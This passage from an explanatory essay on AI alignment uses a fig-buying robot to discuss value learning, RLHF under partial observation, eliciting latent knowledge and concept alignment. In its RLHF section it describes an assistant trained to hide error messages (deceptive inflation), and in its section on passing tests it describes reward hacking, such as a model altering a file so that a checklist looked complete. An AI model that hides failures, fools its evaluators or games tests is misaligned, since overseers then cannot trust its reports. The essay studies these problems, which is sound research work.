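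Learners usually favour simple explanations as well as accurate ones, which can help them learn the intended concept, "fig in the bowl", despite labelling errors. Listing which 15 of the 1,000 scenes are exceptions to that concept takes about 110 bits. If a model of the labeller's eyesight and clumsiness takes more than that to describe, a learner that selects the shortest overall description should keep the intended concept and treat the exceptions as noise. But a robot that lives with people needs a model of them anyway. Once it has one, referring to the labeller's beliefs could take few extra bits, and the advantage of doing so grows with the number of mislabelled scenes. So a system might learn the intended concept before it has a good model of people, then switch to another concept later. *Can few shot learning teach AI right from wrong* observes that designers who rely on examples are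 in a sense hoping that the AI won't be smart enough to find the true explanation of the examples, which is that people picked them.

### Aiming at the causes of the data

A natural response is to aim the goal at what caused the data. For camera images, the goal would be about the fruit that produced the image, as Hibbard recommended. The bridge-building classifier in *Stable Pointers to Value II* works this way. It might reject a way of fooling itself that no example covered, because no bridge gets built.

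But as with the pictures of diamonds, the designers have to say which cause they mean, because the causes of a button press include the farm, the fig and the labeller's belief.

Arbital considers several ways to narrow it down. The designers could forbid the learned rule from using the system's model of the labeller. But the rule could still depend on the labeller indirectly, through a very complicated condition on the object's shape and shine that happens to be true of whatever fools this person. Perhaps designers could prevent this by capping the complexity of the learned fig concept. They could also tell the robot to stay close to the examples, so that it always buys the same brand from the same supermarket. That would probably get real figs, but the robot couldn't buy any when the supermarket closes.

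The robot could also describe a wax fig to the owner and ask whether it counts. It has to describe the case rather than try it out, because trying it out would reveal what produces the label, which is not what the owner wanted to convey. If the robot puts a wax fig in the bowl and the labeller presses the button, the result favours "looks like a fig". If the robot presses the button itself, the result favours "someone presses the button".

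Arbital doesn't treat the problem as hopeless, and suggests a small test for proposed solutions in which the simulated labeller makes regular mistakes and the system can press the button only after training.

### Feedback from someone who sees part of the outcome

Developers often train language models on comparisons instead of labels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two results, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to score well on the reward model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what this training produces when the people comparing results see only part of what happened.

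They start from a standard model of choice. If two courses of events have values G(*s*) and G(*s*′), a person prefers *s* with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(*s*) − G(*s*′)))),

where a larger β means more consistent choices. If the person sees everything, enough comparisons reveal G up to a constant, and the constant makes no difference to which behaviour is best. A person who sees only an observation *o* compares expected values instead, weighting each possible course of events by the belief B(*s* | *o*). If each course of events always produces the same observation, standard training then learns how good things look to that person.

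The main example is an assistant that installs software while the user reads a log. Installing some drivers is worth 1. The assistant can stop there or try to install a second package, where success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. It can also add a command that discards error messages, so that a failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and the user dislikes hidden errors, so a hidden failure is worth 1 less than a visible one. Suppose also that a user who sees only the drivers in the log thinks it equally likely that the assistant stopped (total value 1) or hid a failure (total value −5). The user then values that log at −2, which is better than the −4 of a visible failure.

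| What the assistant does | True value on average | How good it looks on average |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Tries the package and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the package and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

So training teaches the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The assistant's behaviour looks better than the best behaviour would, and it makes people overestimate the results more. Hiding errors stops being advantageous only when the user is more than five-sixths sure that a short log means a hidden failure.

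However, a user's suspicion can also train the assistant to act badly. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, and the user is 90 per cent sure that a short log conceals a failure. The assistant ought to stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. But to the user, stopping looks worth −4.4, while openly trying the package both is and looks worth −2.5. Training therefore favours trying the package, which will probably fail but avoids suspicion. This is called *overjustification*: the assistant reduces people's underestimates by sacrificing real value. For example, a fig robot might spend the afternoon photographing receipts to avoid suspicion.

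Lang and colleagues prove that if one behaviour looks best but isn't, and another is best but doesn't look it, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second. How good a behaviour looks equals its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so a behaviour that is worse but looks better must have a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate.

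The theorem assumes that people's choices fit the formula, but real people's choices don't. Lang and colleagues think the problem could be at least as bad in reality. It would not arise in the unrealistic case of a perfect reasoner who already knew exactly how the assistant behaves, because that person could give correct feedback without looking at the log.

### Working back from what the person believed

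If designers knew what the user believed after seeing each log, they could correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated user in four versions of the installation problem. Standard training produced the wrong behaviour in all four. Training that accounted for the user's beliefs produced the right behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

The correction can fail even when the designers know the user's beliefs exactly. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so the user's choices can't show whether the user prefers one to the other. A reward function that greatly favours switching them off therefore fits the feedback perfectly.

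Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make the approach more realistic by assuming that people think in terms of a few features, since nobody forms probabilities over every detail of what an AI did. The true value of an outcome is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the person likes that feature. The person's feedback is the same sum, but with the features the person believes are there.

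Suppose the owner cares whether the figs in a bag are ripe and whether they are mouldy inside. She usually judges a bag from the outside and scores it 2 if it looks ripe. However many bags she scores this way, the robot can't tell from the scores whether she likes or dislikes mould, or how much. (Lang and Forré give the example of a security flaw that a reviewer of computer code never notices.) One day she cuts a ripe fig open, sees mould and gives the bag −3. The robot can now infer that mould lowers her score by 5. It can also go back to an earlier bag that she scored 2, work out that she didn't know about the mould in it, and revise the score to −3.

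The method tolerates mistakes as long as the robot knows what she believed and every feature that matters is sometimes visible to her. Lang and Forré's exact condition is that the features she believes she sees must be enough, in combination, to reconstruct the features of any outcome that could occur.

Nobody has a list of the owner's features, so Lang and Forré suggest using the internal states of a capable AI model instead. This would work if a linear map could turn those states into her features and beliefs. To imitate her beliefs, designers might prompt the model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version that might share her blind spots. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it. It also assumes that the model contains her concepts in some form, which was the difficulty with warming figs.

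### Two kinds of reporter

Designers could instead get the system to give the owner more of the information it holds. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, describes a model that predicts what cameras will show. Some plans would involve tampering with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. The model may represent the tampering internally, but the screen would not show it. As with the diamond in the vault, the designers train a reporter to answer questions about what is happening.

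This training could produce either of two different reporters. A *direct translator* reads the answer from the predictor's own model of the world. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the screen would believe and reports that. The two score equally well if the designers train only on questions that people can answer correctly. If people get some of the training answers wrong, the human simulator scores better, just as "the labeller thinks there is a fig" scored better than "there is a fig". But if the robot hangs up its picture of figs, the direct translator would report no figs, while the human simulator would report figs.

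ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a strategy that uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so designers could exclude a pure human simulator by rewarding reporters whose answers change. But a reporter could also pass by changing its answers in some irrelevant way, such as describing the lighting differently, so the test rewards answers that depend on the facts, whether or not those answers are true.

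ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map the AI's model of the world onto a human's. For every training strategy it had thought of when it offered prizes for solutions, ARC could describe a case where the model would give plainly bad answers despite having the knowledge to give better ones. ARC was judging strategies by their worst case, and its *Prizes for ELK proposals* left open whether such cases occur in practice.

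Experiments give some grounds for hope. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who found that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and Burns and colleagues (2022), who found directions in a network's activity that track whether statements are true, without using any labels for truth. So a model often has the relevant knowledge before it reliably expresses it. The paper's method is to train a model under many levels of oversight, telling it each time how good the evaluator is, and then to ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. For figs, the robot would learn what passes at a glance, what passes a squeeze and what passes when someone cuts the fruit open, and would then buy figs as if for an inspector who misses nothing. But the training has no examples of that inspector, so the robot could extrapolate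 to "someone who can't be fooled" or just to "someone a bit stricter than the strictest person so far", since both fit every level it has seen.

### Passing the test and missing the task

Trained systems do learn to satisfy the judge. Lang and Forré recount several cases. In 2017, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. In a 2024 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a simulated overseer couldn't tell whether the agent had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. Denison and colleagues reported a language model that altered a file so that a checklist looked complete to a simulated evaluator. Wen and colleagues found that feedback could train models to mislead people who were short of time or expertise into thinking the models' answers and programs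 were better than they were.

This can happen even when the judge makes no mistakes. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Every reward in training had been correct, but the rewards were the same whether the agent was aiming for the coin or for the end of the level.

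ImpossibleBench, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini published in 2025, tests for something similar in language models that write code. It gives a model a programming task whose automatic tests contradict the written instructions. A solution that follows the instructions can't pass, so a model that passes must have satisfied the tests by violating the instructions.

It is tempting to conclude that such a model's goal is about the tests. The behaviour is evidence for that, but other explanations predict it too. The model might have decided that the tests show what the user really wants and that the instructions are out of date. Or it might have a habit of making tests pass that has little to do with any goal. Similarly, if the robot fills the bowl with wax figs, there are at least three possible reasons:

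| Why the robot brought wax figs | If it finds out they are wax | If it finds out the camera above the bowl is broken |
|---|---|---|
| It wants fruit and mistook the wax for fruit | It goes back to the store | It fetches figs anyway |
| It wants the camera to show figs | It leaves them there | It repairs the camera |
| It thinks the owner wants an ornament | It leaves them there | It fetches wax figs anyway |

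A single errand can't distinguish between these explanations. The CoinRun experiment is informative because moving the coin separated two goals that had always coincided. But it shows only that the agent wasn't reliably pursuing the coin. Its goal might have been to reach the end wall or to move right, or it might have had only a reflex to run.

### Does understanding the word settle it?

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that language models had made part of the problem much easier. He said GPT-4 could already distinguish ordinary good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people, and that people could get its judgements by asking. Earlier writers on AI risk had often thought it would be very hard to write a function that did this, but Barnett thought developers now more or less had one.

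Eliezer Yudkowsky and others replied that they had never doubted that a capable AI would *understand* what people want. They expected the difficulty to be making it act on that understanding. Barnett's point, however, was that if a model gives its judgements on request, designers can use them, for example to score another system's plans, whatever the model's own goals are.

That is an advance for the fig errand, because the owner no longer needs 1,000 labelled scenes. She can say "figs, the fruit, not wax ones", and a good language model will apply this correctly to nearly every case she can think of. The model can also raise cases she hasn't thought of.

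But if the designers train the robot to satisfy a language model's judgement, the language model replaces the person at the button. The robot's score now depends on the model's verdict, so the robot can score just as well by fooling the model as by finding figs. How much this matters depends on how hard the robot searches for ways to fool the model and on how much the model can see.

Understanding can also hurt as well as help. A system that knows exactly what "fig" means probably also knows what the owner will accept as a fig. Training could make either concept the system's goal, and whenever the owner mislabels something, the labels fit what she accepts better than what is actually a fig.

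### Making an internal concept the goal

If the right concept is already inside the system, perhaps engineers can find it and connect the system's planning to it without using labels. In *The Plan*, John Wentworth (2025) proposes to understand abstraction well enough for interpretability to work reliably, look through the AI's concepts for a good target, and then "Retarget the Search". This assumes that the AI has a general search process whose target engineers can change, as a driver can enter a new address into a navigation system.

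For the robot, the engineers would find F and make the target the state of affairs that F stands for in the robot's forecasts. If the planner instead maximized F's activity, it would be scoring the robot's own estimate. The engineers would therefore need to understand where F is and how the planner uses it. They would also need to know that F distinguishes figs from wax in the unusual situations a strong planner might bring about, not just in the ones they tested.

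Wentworth acknowledges that much of this is missing. He divides the remaining work into two parts. The first is to study the world and work out which summaries suit which physical systems, as temperature suits a gas. His work on natural latents helps identify what information a summary should contain, but not how a mind would represent it or what laws connect one summary to another. The second part is to study minds and look for general rules about how patterns in the world end up inside a trained network. He calls this part "much more wide open".

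One commenter doubts that the plan would work even with a finished theory. Concepts such as love and humour may be natural only for minds built like ours. People's values also change as they learn and reflect, in ways that depend on how human minds work, so installing today's concept of love in an AI wouldn't make its values develop as ours would. The commenter thinks designers would have to point to something more indirect, such as what people would want after much more thought, and doubts that the network would already contain a simple concept of this.

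The objection is much weaker for figs, so the errand may be a good first test of the plan. Another commenter's point, which applies even to figs, is that networks learn in small steps that each have to reduce error a little, so they can't reach a solution whose parts are useless until all of them are in place. The concepts a network learns may therefore depend on the route its training took, and a theory based only on the world might not account for this.

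### Agreeing on concepts first

Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can align their values. In their simplest example, a young child watches someone pour the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and still says that the tall glass holds more. An adult and a child who both want fair shares may still quarrel, and more talk about fairness wouldn't help, because the child has no concept of volume.

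They also give examples from AI. One image classifier learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. A self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road away from a crosswalk. They attribute the death to the car's concept of a pedestrian, which didn't cover people crossing there. Both systems used a familiar word for a category that nobody intended.

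Rane and colleagues want talking with an AI system to be functionally equivalent to talking with another person. They say people understand each other because they have similar bodies and experiences and adjust to each other as they talk, not because they share definitions. For example, when the owner asks for "ripe" figs and the robot brings ones that are still firm, she shows it what she meant. They suggest measuring this adjustment with methods from cognitive science, including one that predicts how well two people will solve a problem together.

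Such conversations would catch many errors, but they share a weakness with labels. A robot that learns to talk about figs exactly as its owner does may have learned the concept of a fig or a very good model of how she talks. Rane and colleagues partly recognise this problem, citing Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" near a rabbit and can't tell whether the word means a rabbit or an undetached part of one. They conclude that designers should look for a shared conceptual structure behind the words, but caution that similar internal representations don't guarantee that a model uses human concepts in a human way.

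A robot may also be unable to learn all its concepts before it starts learning values. Whether carbon-14 counted as carbon depended on what someone wanted the diamond for, and whether a fig with a dead wasp in it counts as vegetarian depends on why the robot's owner avoids meat. Learning concepts first still makes sense for most errands, since a robot that can't recognize figs won't benefit from knowing that its owner likes them. But some questions about what a word covers have no answer until the owner says what she cares about, so the robot will have to ask her about both together.
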